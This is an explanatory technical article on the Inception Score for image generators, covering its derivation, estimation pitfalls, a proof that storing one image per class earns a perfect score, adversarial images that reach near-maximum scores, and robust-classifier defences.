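# Perfect Inception Scores from one image per class, and the gaming of proxy metrics

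## How the Inception Score works

The Inception Score (IS) rates image generators, which are models that turn random input into new images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as an automatic alternative to human judges. The method runs every generated image through the Inception network, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. The score rises when the network strongly favours a single label for each image and when the labels are spread evenly across all the images together. A higher score is better. Researchers now rely more on newer metrics but still report the IS alongside them. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) includes it to allow comparison with earlier results, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to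 FID 1.11* (2026) reports a score of 282.0 on ImageNet.

The Inception Score is a proxy metric, a number that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure directly. The workshop report *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the example of using the number of students taught as a proxy for what they understood. Gaming a proxy metric means improving the number without improving the quality, intentionally or not.

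### Why generators were hard to compare

Salimans and colleagues were working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. During training, the discriminator learns to tell the two apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real.

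The standard measure for many other generative models is likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real images outside its training data. A GAN cannot be evaluated this way because it produces samples without a formula for the probability of any given image. The training loss does not help much either, because each generator's loss depends on the particular discriminator it was trained against.

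Goodfellow and colleagues used a stopgap, the Parzen window estimate. It involves drawing many samples from the generator, placing a small bell curve on each, and treating the sum of the curves as the model's probability distribution. They warned that the method works poorly in high dimensions, but called it the best available. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that it was easy to game. They sorted the training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into 10,000 clusters and stored the average image of each. A "generator" that only replayed these averages scored 313, compared with 225 for the GAN and 243 for samples from the true distribution. Its true log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to any image outside its store.

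A model can have a very good likelihood and still produce almost nothing worth looking at, so even an exact likelihood would not have been a reliable measure of sample quality. Theis and colleagues describe a model that outputs white noise 99% of the time and samples from an excellent model the other 1%. Its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, below the excellent model's, while the log-likelihoods of real models on small colour images can differ by thousands.

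That left human judges, so Salimans and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort real images from generated ones. The results varied with the task's set-up and the workers' motivation. They also changed drastically when workers got feedback on their mistakes, because the workers learned which flaws to look for, which made the same generator look worse. *HYPE* (Zhou, 2019) described the human evaluations of those years as ad hoc, neither standardised nor validated, and used perception research to build a more consistent protocol.

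The difficulty remains. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) asked six trained annotators to judge visual flaws in images from three current models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.39 when they rated whole images from 1 to 5 and 0.82 when they marked the flawed regions with a brush.

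### From labels to a score

For an image x, the Inception network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 classes, and these probabilities add up to 1. They form the conditional label distribution, p(y|x). A sharp photograph of a lynx should put nearly all the probability on "lynx", while a grey smear should spread it over many labels. Averaging these distributions over all the images the generator produces gives the marginal distribution, p(y), which describes the overall mix of labels.

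Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. For a thousand classes, the maximum is ln 1,000, or just under 10 in bits, which use logarithms to base 2. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, measured the average entropy of p(y|x). It was 1.97 bits for photographs from ImageNet's validation set and 6.51 for images of random pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, it was 4.66, closer to the value for random pixels than to the value for ImageNet.

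The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For each label, it takes the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The Inception Score takes the divergence of each image's labels from the overall mix, averages it over the generator's images (E stands for that average), and exponentiates the result:

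IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

The exponential only makes the values easier to compare. Without it, and with the divergence written out as a sum over labels, the expression splits in two:

ln IS = E[ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) ] − E[ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y) ]

The first term is the average entropy of the individual images with its sign reversed, −H(y|x). In the second term, ln p(y) does not depend on the image, so the average acts only on p(y|x), and the average of p(y|x) is p(y) by definition. The second term, with its minus sign, is therefore H(y), the entropy of the overall mix. Hence:

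ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

This difference is the mutual information between image and label, which is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. The label is whatever the Inception network outputs, and the formula does not measure whether that output is correct.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "cat" and "truck", and gives half of a generator's images 90% cat and 10% truck, and the other half the reverse. The overall mix is even, so H(y) is ln 2, or 0.693. Each image has an entropy of 0.325. The difference is 0.368, so the score is e^0.368, or about 1.45. If the generator makes only the cat images, each image's label probabilities match the overall mix, so the divergence is zero and the score drops to 1. If it makes both kinds in equal numbers and the classifier labels each image with certainty, the score is 2.

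The divergence is never negative, so ln IS is at least 0 and the score is at least 1. H(y|x) cannot fall below 0 and H(y) cannot exceed ln 1,000, so the score cannot exceed 1,000. It reaches 1,000 only when the classifier assigns every image a single label with certainty and uses each of the 1,000 labels equally often. *Poolformer* (2025) states the general result that the score ranges from 1 to K for a classifier with K classes.

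A bad generator whose images resembled no class and had evenly spread labels would score 1, the worst possible, because each image's label distribution would equal the marginal. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, wrongly suspected that such a generator could fool the metric.

One can read the score as an effective number of classes. A generator that produces ten perfectly recognisable classes in equal shares would score 10. With perfectly even labels and the 1.97 bits per image that Barratt and Sharma measured on ImageNet photographs, the formula gives about 255, which is lower than the 282.0 of 2026. This reading also explains why real photographs from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, score about 11.2. The Inception network sorts them into ImageNet's much finer categories, which include many breeds of dog where CIFAR-10 has only "dog".

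### Estimating the score

In practice, researchers compute the score from a finite sample. Salimans and colleagues recommended 50,000 images because the score partly measures diversity, which a small sample shows poorly. Researchers usually split these into ten groups of 5,000. For each group, they average the label distributions to estimate p(y), compute each image's divergence from that average, take the mean of the divergences and exponentiate it. They report the mean of the ten scores, with the standard deviation as the error bar. Public code such as *inception_score.py* defaults to ten splits.

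Five thousand images over a thousand classes is only five per class, which Barratt and Sharma considered too few for a good estimate of p(y). They also showed that the number of groups slightly changes the score. With the same number of images, the mean score fell from 9.91 with one group to 9.81 with twenty.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) explains why small samples lower the Inception Score. In a small sample, some labels appear too often by chance and others too rarely, so the estimated mix looks less even than the true one. This lowers the estimate of H(y), and therefore the score. The size of the shortfall depends on the generator as well as the sample size, so using the same number of images for two generators does not make the comparison fair. The paper's remedy is to compute the score at several sample sizes, plot it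 against one divided by the sample size, and extend the nearly straight line to zero, which corresponds to an infinite sample.

The choice of network matters more. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with three ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 75.6% and 77.7%, and got 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9. They noted that differences of that size could easily account for a "state-of-the-art" generator's lead over its rivals. They also found that the most commonly used code loaded a version of the Inception network with 1,008 outputs, so the highest possible score in that code is technically 1,008.

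### The evidence for the score

Salimans and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10. They showed Mechanical Turk workers an even mixture of real photographs and images from their best generator, and the workers classified 78.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score (presumably ranking each image by its own divergence term), the workers' accuracy fell to 71.4%, about a quarter of the way to chance.

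This evidence is real but fairly thin. The paper doesn't say how many votes the comparison used, although another of the conference's reviewers had asked for sample sizes. The workers were also not very good judges. Salimans and colleagues themselves could pick out the generated images with more than 95% accuracy, and they suspected that the workers were unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or unmotivated. The test also covers only half of the formula, because picking the best single images from one generator can show that low entropy per image goes with realism, but not that H(y) measures variety.

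The evidence for variety comes from a different experiment, which concerns mode dropping, a well-known weakness of GANs in which the generator fails to produce some of the kinds of sample in its training data. In the extreme case, called collapse, the generator produces practically the same image whatever its random input. Salimans and colleagues traced this to the discriminator processing each image separately. It cannot detect that the generated images all look alike, so they all drift towards whichever point currently passes as most realistic. Their countermeasure, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about how close each image is to the others in its batch.

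Salimans and colleagues then removed their techniques one by one and recomputed the score. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) lists a score of 8.09 for the full method, and *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) lists 4.36 for the version trained without class labels. Removing minibatch discrimination lowered the score even further. Every model that even partly collapsed had a relatively low score, and real photographs had the highest. Salimans and colleagues concluded that the score correlates well with human judgement, though for these models they relied on their own opinion of the sample images.

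The agreement was weaker on other data. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) found only a minor correlation between score and visible quality. On celebrity faces, badly broken images scored close to real photographs, and collapsed generators scored almost as well as working ones. Faces are a hard case for the score because ImageNet's classes were not designed to distinguish them, and even the real photographs scored only 3.29. Barratt and Sharma concluded more generally that the original score suits only generators trained on ImageNet, which excludes the dataset its inventors used to validate it.

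Salimans and colleagues called the score a "rough guide to evaluate models that were trained via some independent criterion". They warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier labels confidently even though they don't show the object. They had tried a closely related quantity as a training objective, with less success.

The warning applies to people who train on the score, but the formula also has a weakness that exists without any optimisation. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that the score contains no information about the distribution the generator is supposed to match, because the calculation never uses real images. Chong and Forsyth add that the score ignores variety within a class. The collapsed models of 2016 scored badly because they had lost whole classes, which lowers H(y). Mode dropping within classes, even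 down to one image per class, need not change either entropy.

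## Why one image per class earns a perfect score

A generator could store 1,000 images, one for each ImageNet class, and output one at random with equal probability. If the Inception network gives each image its own label with complete certainty, the generator's Inception Score is 1,000, the highest possible, even though it can only show one lynx, one teapot and one school bus.

### The proof

Number the classes from 1 to 1,000 and call the stored image of class k x_k.

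For each stored image x_k, the classifier assigns probability 1 to label k and 0 to every other label. Each distribution p(y|x_k) therefore has zero entropy, so the average entropy, H(y|x), is 0.

The overall mix, p(y), is the average of the thousand distributions. Each label gets a probability of 1 from one image and 0 from the other 999, so its share of the mix is 1/1,000. The mix is perfectly even, and its entropy, H(y), is therefore ln 1,000, or about 6.908. Putting the two values into the formula gives:

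ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x) = ln 1,000 − 0, so IS = 1,000

The proof holds no matter how many different lynxes the generator can draw, because the score depends on each image only through its label probabilities. Suppose a generator produces endless different lynxes, all with the same label probabilities. Replacing them with a single lynx that also has those probabilities leaves every term in the average unchanged, so the score stays the same. Doing this for every class reduces the generator to a store of 1,000 images without changing its score.

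Replacing all the images in a class with a single image can raise the score, because the network's predictions are more confident for some real images of a class, such as lynx, than for others. If the generator keeps only the image with the lowest-entropy prediction in each class, and the labels stay evenly spread, H(y|x) falls and the score rises.

### Worked numbers

Suppose a classifier has the labels "cat", "truck" and "boat". A generator stores one picture of each, and the classifier is certain about all three. The generator scores 3, the maximum for three labels.

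A second generator draws any number of different cats, trucks and boats in equal shares. The classifier gives each image a probability of 0.90 for the right label and 0.05 for each of the others. The labels are evenly distributed, so H(y) is ln 3, or 1.099. The entropy of each image's label probabilities is −0.90 ln 0.90 − 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05, or 0.394. The difference is 0.704, so the Inception Score is e^0.704, or about 2.02, however many different images the generator draws. It scores lower than the three stored pictures because the classifier assigns slightly lower probabilities to the right labels.

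The Inception network never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, because its last step, a softmax, gives every label a probability above zero. A store of real image files would therefore score slightly below 1,000. The table gives the score for 1,000 classes, assuming the network classifies every stored image with the same confidence and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 labels.

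| Probability of the top label | Entropy per image | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.016 | about 362 |
| 0.99 | 0.125 | about 882 |
| 0.999 | 0.015 | about 985 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

When the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.99, the remaining 0.01 contributes 0.115 of the total entropy of 0.125, because it is spread over so many labels.

A generator also needs at least a thousand stored images to reach the maximum score. Mutual information is symmetric, so ln IS also equals H(x) − H(x|y), the uncertainty about which image the generator picked minus the uncertainty left once the label is known. This difference can't exceed H(x), which is at most ln n for a generator with n stored images, so its score is at most n.

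A generator that produces only one image can score no higher than 1, the worst possible score, even if the image is a flawless photograph. Che, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* that a generator that had collapsed to one very bad image could have a perfect score, because p(y|x) can have high entropy and the overall mix low entropy. Those conditions actually produce a low score. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) gave the correct value of 1.0 for this case in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*. The score therefore detects collapse to a single image, but it can miss collapse to one image per class.

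### Where the argument came from

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) made an early version of this argument about a measure other than the Inception Score. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, they trained generators to produce an image of a requested class and measured how often the Inception network gave the image the intended label. They noted that a model that had memorised one example from each ImageNet class "would do very well by this metric".

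In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) stated without proof that a model producing only one image per class can get a perfect Inception Score. Such a model would do badly on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images by the network's internal features. They added that the Inception Score penalises a generator for missing classes but not for missing other kinds of variation in the data.

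Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018) explained in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* that the score leaves out the entropy of P(X|Y), the spread of images within a label, so one good image per class would maximise the score. In the same year, Barratt and Sharma wrote out the two conditions for a score of 1,000. Borji (2018) repeated the example in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, a survey of more than 24 quantitative measures, but called the score "high" rather than perfect. "High" is more accurate for real image files because the softmax never gives exact certainty.

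### Real photographs score much lower

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an Inception Score of 232.2 for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. A set of 1,000 images, one per class, would beat that even if the classifier assigned each image's class a probability of only 0.90.

Real photographs lose points because many of them are ambiguous to the classifier. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with single numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1. The classifier estimates which curve each number came from. Numbers near zero could belong to either, so the true data score less than 2. The best possible generator under this version of the score outputs only plus and minus infinity, which never occur in the data. The classifier is certain about both, so the generator scores exactly 2.

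They nevertheless suggest that one can "in some sense" treat the score of a validation set as an upper bound for generators, and Borji also says that the score of real images can serve as one. It isn't a bound in the mathematical sense, because the stored images score higher. For the same reason, Lucic and colleagues are not quite right that a generator that stored the whole training set would score perfectly. It would get the same score as the training photographs, and it could do better by keeping only the most confidently labelled photograph in each class.

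The published scores for real photographs are inconsistent. Barratt and Sharma also scored 50,000 validation photographs, but got 63.0, 63.7 and 65.9 with their three networks. These scores are hard to reconcile with their own figure of 1.97 bits per photograph, which implies a score of about 255.

The order of the photographs is a likely explanation, but the paper does not say whether the researchers shuffled them. They used the usual ten groups of 5,000. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so if the files were in class order, each group would contain only 100 classes, and its overall mix would be far less even than the full set's.

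A rough calculation supports this, but not exactly. If all the probability in a group fell on its own 100 labels, the score would be 100 × 2^−1.97, or about 26. To reach 63, about 19% of the probability would have to fall outside the group, spread evenly across the other 900 labels. The networks mislabel about a quarter of the photographs and give some probability to wrong labels even when they are right, so 19% is possible. It may be high, because many mistakes are between similar classes, which could well be in the same group.

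The standard deviation across the ten groups is better evidence. With the first network it was 8.3, or 13% of the score, compared with 1% for CIFAR-10. Random groups of 5,000 photographs should score nearly the same, but groups containing different classes may score differently.

Small groups alone would not lower the score that much. The usual first-order correction for estimating the entropy of K labels from N samples is (K − 1)/2N. For 1,000 labels and 5,000 photographs this is 0.1, which would lower 255 to about 231, close to the 2026 figure of 232.2. The best estimate for real photographs therefore seems to be between 230 and 255, and 63 is probably an artefact.

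### Experiments with missing classes and missing images

Zhou and colleagues simulated the loss of whole classes. They represented each class by one point, which the classifier labeled correctly with certainty. They then removed points at random, 1,000 times for each number of removals, and recalculated the average divergence. The average generally rose with the number of classes left, whether all classes were equally common or their frequencies followed a bell curve. They concluded that the score captures mode dropping and the generator's diversity.

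Zhou and colleagues, however, started with a generator that produces one image per class. When k equally common classes remain, the formula gives a score of exactly k, so one image per class counts as full diversity in the simulation. They acknowledged that if a class has several variants and the generator produces only one, the score does not reflect the loss when the classifier's labels match the classes of the data.

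The condition about matching labels matters because the finer ImageNet labels capture some of the variety within CIFAR-10's classes. A generator with one image per class can therefore score at most 10, while the real photographs score 11.2. Zhou and colleagues suggested that this is why the ImageNet classifier may be a good choice for CIFAR-10.

That advantage almost disappears with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself. They found that this classifier's predictions had an entropy below 0.05 for 99.6% of the real photographs. If the predicted labels are spread evenly across the ten classes, the photographs would score above 9.4 out of 10, while the ten stored images would score at most 10.

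In *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Barua, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested the loss of images within classes. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. From each dataset they kept all the classes but only a small number of different images, varied from 30 to 100, and repeated those images until the set was back to its original size. They don't make clear whether these numbers are totals or counts per class. In a separate test, they kept between two and ten classes.

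| Dataset | Classifier's labels | Images missing within classes | Whole classes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Match the data | Score did not detect it | Score detected it |
| ImageNet | Match the data | Score did not detect it | Score detected it |
| CIFAR-10 | Do not match | Score responded inconsistently | Score did not detect it |
| SVHN | Do not match | Score responded inconsistently | Score did not detect it |

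The paper does not link these results to the labels, but the pattern fits the theory well. Barua and colleagues trained a separate classifier for MNIST and used the ImageNet one for the other datasets. The score behaved as the proof predicts where the labels matched the data, but where they didn't, changes within a class could shift the labels in either direction.

The FID and the paper's own metric, CrossLID, responded to both kinds of loss. The paper used the experiment to promote CrossLID, and it did not go down to a single image per class. Still, the experiment directly tests the proof's main claim on real images. The ImageNet result matters most because the Inception Score is best suited to that dataset.

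### Repairs that kept the classifier

Several researchers tried to improve the score by changing the formula while still using only label probabilities. Che and colleagues proposed the Mode Score, which brings in the mix of labels in the training data, written here as q(y):

ln MS = E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y) ) ] − KL( p(y) ‖ q(y) )

The new information, q(y), cancels out of the Mode Score. In terms of entropy, the first part is −H(y|x) − Σ p(y) ln q(y), and the part subtracted from it is −H(y) − Σ p(y) ln q(y). The sums containing q(y) cancel, leaving H(y) − H(y|x), which is ln IS. The Mode Score therefore equals the Inception Score, and the 1,000 stored images score 1,000 on it too.

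*Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) pointed out that the two are equivalent. For this reason, *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) used a modified version that does compare the generator's label mix with that of real data. This helps against a generator that produces the classes in the wrong proportions, but not against the stored images, because their labels are evenly distributed, like those of ImageNet's validation set.

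The AM Score of Zhou and colleagues has the same limitation. It adds the divergence between the training data's label mix and the generator's to the average entropy per image, and lower is better. A generator that outputs each stored image as often as its class occurs in the training data brings both terms to zero, the best possible score.

The modified Inception Score, which Borji attributes to Gurumurthy and colleagues, is more successful against this particular generator. It compares images with others of the same class:

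m-IS = exp( E_i[ E_j[ KL( p(y|x_i) ‖ p(y|x_j) ) ] ] )

Here x_i and x_j are two images that the classifier puts in the same class, and the final score is the average over the classes. If a class has only one image, the two distributions are always identical, so the divergence is zero and the score is 1, the minimum. The stored images therefore get the worst possible score on this metric, although they get the best possible Inception Score.

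But this formula measures differences between predictions, not between images. A generator that draws a million different cats, all labelled "cat" with certainty, also scores 1. Two stored images can score higher. Suppose the classifier gives one of them 95% cat and 5% truck, and the other 55% cat and 45% truck. The divergence is 0.409 in one direction and 0.688 in the other, and the exponential of their average is about 1.73.

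Any formula based only on label probabilities must give the same score to a varied generator and to one that stores a single image per class if the classifier makes the same predictions for both, in the same proportions.

Telling them apart requires other information about the images. Odena and colleagues used MS-SSIM, a measure of visual similarity from image compression research, to compare random pairs of images from the same class. Scores run from 0 to 1, and identical images score 1, so MS-SSIM would reveal a generator that stores one image per class. But it is a crude measure of variety. Lesort and colleagues object that it cannot distinguish a generator that draws different kinds of black cats from one that draws cats of different colours.

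Their own method instead trains a new classifier on the generated images and tests it on real ones. A classifier trained on only one cat image should do badly on real cats, so a lack of variety lowers the score.

### Do trained generators behave like this?

One can object that the example is irrelevant to models that people build, since nobody trains a generator to store a thousand images. Odena and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. They measured the variety and recognisability of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in their generators. In 74% of the classes with low variety (an average similarity of at least 0.25), the Inception network labelled at most 1% of images correctly. In 78% of the more varied classes, it labelled more than 1% correctly. They concluded that GANs that drop modes are the most likely to produce poor images, contrary to the popular view that GANs gain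 quality by giving up variety.

If loss of variety always came with poor images, it would lower the score indirectly, through H(y|x). But these generators were weak. The network gave the intended label to only 10.1% of their images, compared with 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. Many of the low-variety classes were probably training failures, so they are little evidence about a generator that produces one convincing image per class.

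Zhou and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where variety fell while the score rose. They trained a simplified version of Odena and colleagues' model, in which a second classifier rewards the generator for images that clearly belong to a class. The reward does not penalize repeated images. In the worst-affected class, the average similarity between images was 0.61, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for three other models that used class labels, and Zhou and colleagues diagnosed a collapse within the class. The model still had an Inception Score of 7.41, higher than a plain GAN's 7.04.

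They then reduced the weight of the classifier's reward to a tenth. The similarity fell to 0.35, which they took to mean the model no longer had any obvious collapse, but the Inception Score also fell, to 7.19. Restoring a part of the original model that they had left out also removed the collapse, and lowered the score further, to 6.48. Anyone choosing among these three versions by Inception Score would have picked the collapsed one.

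The collapse may not have caused the higher score, because the changes could also have made individual images less recognisable. It also wasn't the best way to get a high score, since their own model reached 8.83 without an obvious collapse. Training therefore doesn't normally end in one image per class, as the objection says, but a trained model can lose variety within a class and still outscore versions of itself that kept it.

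## Unrecognisable images with near-maximum Inception Scores

A generator that stores one photograph per class shows real objects, but a high Inception Score doesn't require them. In 2018, Barratt and Sharma scored 986.10 out of 1,000 with images that started as random pixels and showed no object.

### How adversarial examples work

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier confidently gives it a label that doesn't match what people see. The alterations can be too small to notice. An attacker finds them using the classifier's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make a chosen label more probable. Each change has a tiny effect, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing each value raised the label's raw score by 0.0001, changing all of them would raise it by about 15. With the other labels' scores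 unchanged, that would multiply the label's odds by more than three million.

The starting image can be random noise instead of a photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from noise and followed the gradient until a classifier gave the chosen label a probability above 0.9. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. It was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ImageNet classifier, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a single class. The first figure partly reflects the random starting points, but it also means the search can reach a confident label from almost anywhere.

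### From noise to 986

Barratt and Sharma turned this into a generator with four steps:

1. Choose a class, beginning with the first of the 1,000.
2. Draw a starting image.
3. Move every pixel value by 0.001 in the direction that makes the class more probable, and repeat this 100 times.
4. Output the image, go on to the next class, and return to the first after the last.

The cycle gives every class the same number of images, so the labels are almost evenly distributed and H(y) is close to its maximum. The gradient steps bring H(y|x) close to zero. Images that started as random pixels scored 986.10. The logarithm of this score is 0.014 below ln 1,000, which corresponds to the network giving each image's top label a probability of about 0.999.

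They then altered the outputs of a Wasserstein GAN they had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. The altered images scored about 900 (the paper prints both 900.15 and 900.10), as if the model produced about 900 kinds of object. They put the best published scores at the time at around 10. By their own account, the altered images looked no more natural than the GAN's original outputs.

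The generator from the previous section is a special case of this procedure. It starts from training photographs and takes zero steps, so it outputs them unchanged.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues ran a similar attack in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022). For each image, they picked a random label and took 100 gradient steps from a random start. The resulting noise scored 94.87 at CIFAR-10's resolution, about eight times the score of real CIFAR-10 photographs (11.54). At ImageNet's resolution it scored 136.82, below the score of real ImageNet photographs (250.74). Both noise scores are much lower than 986, probably because the search produced images that the network classified with less confidence.

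The attack also works in reverse, by altering real photographs to make the network as uncertain as possible. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 lowered the ImageNet score from 250.74 to 2.88, close to the minimum, although the photographs looked the same.

### A one-dimensional version

Barratt and Sharma's example with two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, has the same problem in a form simple enough to calculate. If both curves have a variance of 2, the best possible classifier gives a number x this probability of coming from the right-hand curve:

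p(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probability is 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.95 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 10. The classifier's confidence increases with distance from the boundary, even where there are no data.

The paper compares four generators without giving most of their scores. They work out as follows, taking the 20 in the second row as a variance too:

| What the generator outputs | Score |
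|---|---|
| The true distribution | about 1.22 |
| One bell curve centred on 0, with variance 20 | about 1.53 |
| Any number between −100 and 100, all equally likely | about 1.97 |
| Plus or minus infinity, equally often | 2 |

The true distribution gets the lowest score. The generator in the third row scores close to the maximum, even though 90% of its numbers lie below −10 or above 10, where real data practically never fall. A more accurate classifier would not fix the problem, because this one is already the best possible for the data. Telling two classes apart does not require recognising inputs that belong to neither.

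### The same images on different networks

The score also depends on the network. Barratt and Sharma used three networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and got scores from 9.74 to 11.24. Even the two that were versions of the same design, Inception v3, gave scores that differed by 11.5% on CIFAR-10, though by only 3.5% on ImageNet's validation photographs.

The larger gap on CIFAR-10 makes sense because the networks are far less certain about those images, so small differences in their weights can matter more. Barratt and Sharma attribute the differences to chance in training, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The two versions came from different software libraries, which may prepare images differently, and the third network had a different design.

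Given this sensitivity, scoring the images again on a second network is an easy way to check for gaming. An attack follows the gradient of one network and may work less well on others. The check is unreliable, however, because adversarial examples often fool networks that the attacker never used.

Barratt and Sharma proposed a revised score that leaves out the exponential and estimates the overall label mix from all the images together. This removes the effect of splitting the images into groups, but adversarial images can still score highly because the revised score uses the same label probabilities.

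### Choosing models by their score

Few researchers would run such an attack on purpose, and Salimans and colleagues had warned against optimising the score directly. Barratt and Sharma argued that ordinary research practice also optimises the score, though more weakly. Researchers use it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which network design to publish. Each choice favours whatever raises the score, including any adversarial patterns in the images. Barratt and Sharma expected the effect across the field to become significant only over a long time, and they offered no experiment to support the claim.

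Later experiments give it partial support. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective GAN Architecture Search* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that tries out generator designs and learns from a reward. When the reward was the Inception Score alone, the chosen design had an Inception Score of 8.81 on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 15.64 (lower is better). When the reward also included the FID, the chosen design had an Inception Score of 8.51 and an FID of 11.26. Selecting on the Inception Score alone therefore gave a higher Inception Score but a worse FID, though this compares only two designs.

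An earlier search, in *AutoGAN* (Gong, Chang and colleagues, 2019), also used the Inception Score as the reward but had a better outcome. Its best design, from the same set of possible designs that Tian and colleagues searched, set a record FID of 12.42. A search guided by the Inception Score can therefore find a design that does well on both metrics.

Stronger selection has a clearer drawback. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. For each image they needed, they generated up to 256 candidates and kept the one that a classifier built on the CLIP or DINO network matched most strongly to the requested class. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but beyond a certain point the FID got worse. More of the selected images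 resembled real ones, but together they covered less of the variety in the real data. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking".

The images here became less varied, though individually they seem to have improved. This fits the claim that selection distorts the results, but not the prediction that the images drift towards adversarial examples. A likely reason is that selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, whereas gradient steps can move an image anywhere.

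### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

The most direct defence is to replace the Inception network with a classifier that is harder to fool, such as one produced by adversarial training. Throughout this training, developers alter each image within a fixed limit to make the classifier's error as large as possible, then teach it to give the right label anyway. Researchers call the resulting classifier robust.

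Alfarra and colleagues trained a robust Inception network and recalculated both metrics. These are the Inception Scores for CIFAR-10:

| Images | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.54 | 9.94 |
| Photographs altered by up to 0.005 per pixel value | 2.62 | 5.49 |
| Photographs altered by up to 0.01 per pixel value | 2.50 | 3.91 |
| Noise made to score well | 94.87 | 1.01 |

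The robust FID was also harder to game. Noise that lowered the ordinary FID to 1.05, almost a perfect match with ImageNet, lowered the robust FID only to 340.

The noise result may be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence. A score of 1.01 means the network's label probabilities were almost the same for every image, so the 100 gradient steps had hardly any useful effect. A stronger search might have found images that score well.

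In an earlier experiment, described in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from random blurry images with the average colours and shapes of a class, then followed a robust classifier's gradient towards that class. The results were recognisable animals and objects. With a robust classifier, raising the probability of "lynx" tends to require adding visible features of a lynx.

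These images also scored 259.0 on the ordinary Inception Score for ImageNet, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading generator. Their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which the Inception network also labels confidently, so the score can still overrate recognisable images.

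A robust network also doesn't prevent gaming with the thousand stored images, which would still earn the maximum score if the network labelled them with certainty. Salvatore and colleagues put the confidence of robust networks at 60–70% on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at 95% or more. Lower confidence reduces the score of real photographs but not the maximum, so the room for gaming may even grow.

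Recent work supports the defence in other metrics. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested networks that judge which of two images is more similar to a third. On one set of human judgements, a standard CLIP network agreed with people 85.1% of the time, but an attack reduced this to 0%. After adversarial training, agreement was 91.1% without an attack and 71.8% with one. On a second set, the robust network agreed with people only 20.3% of the time under attack, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also started from a grey image and adjusted it to match a photograph as closely as possible according to each network. This produced noise with the standard network but a recognisable picture with the robust one.

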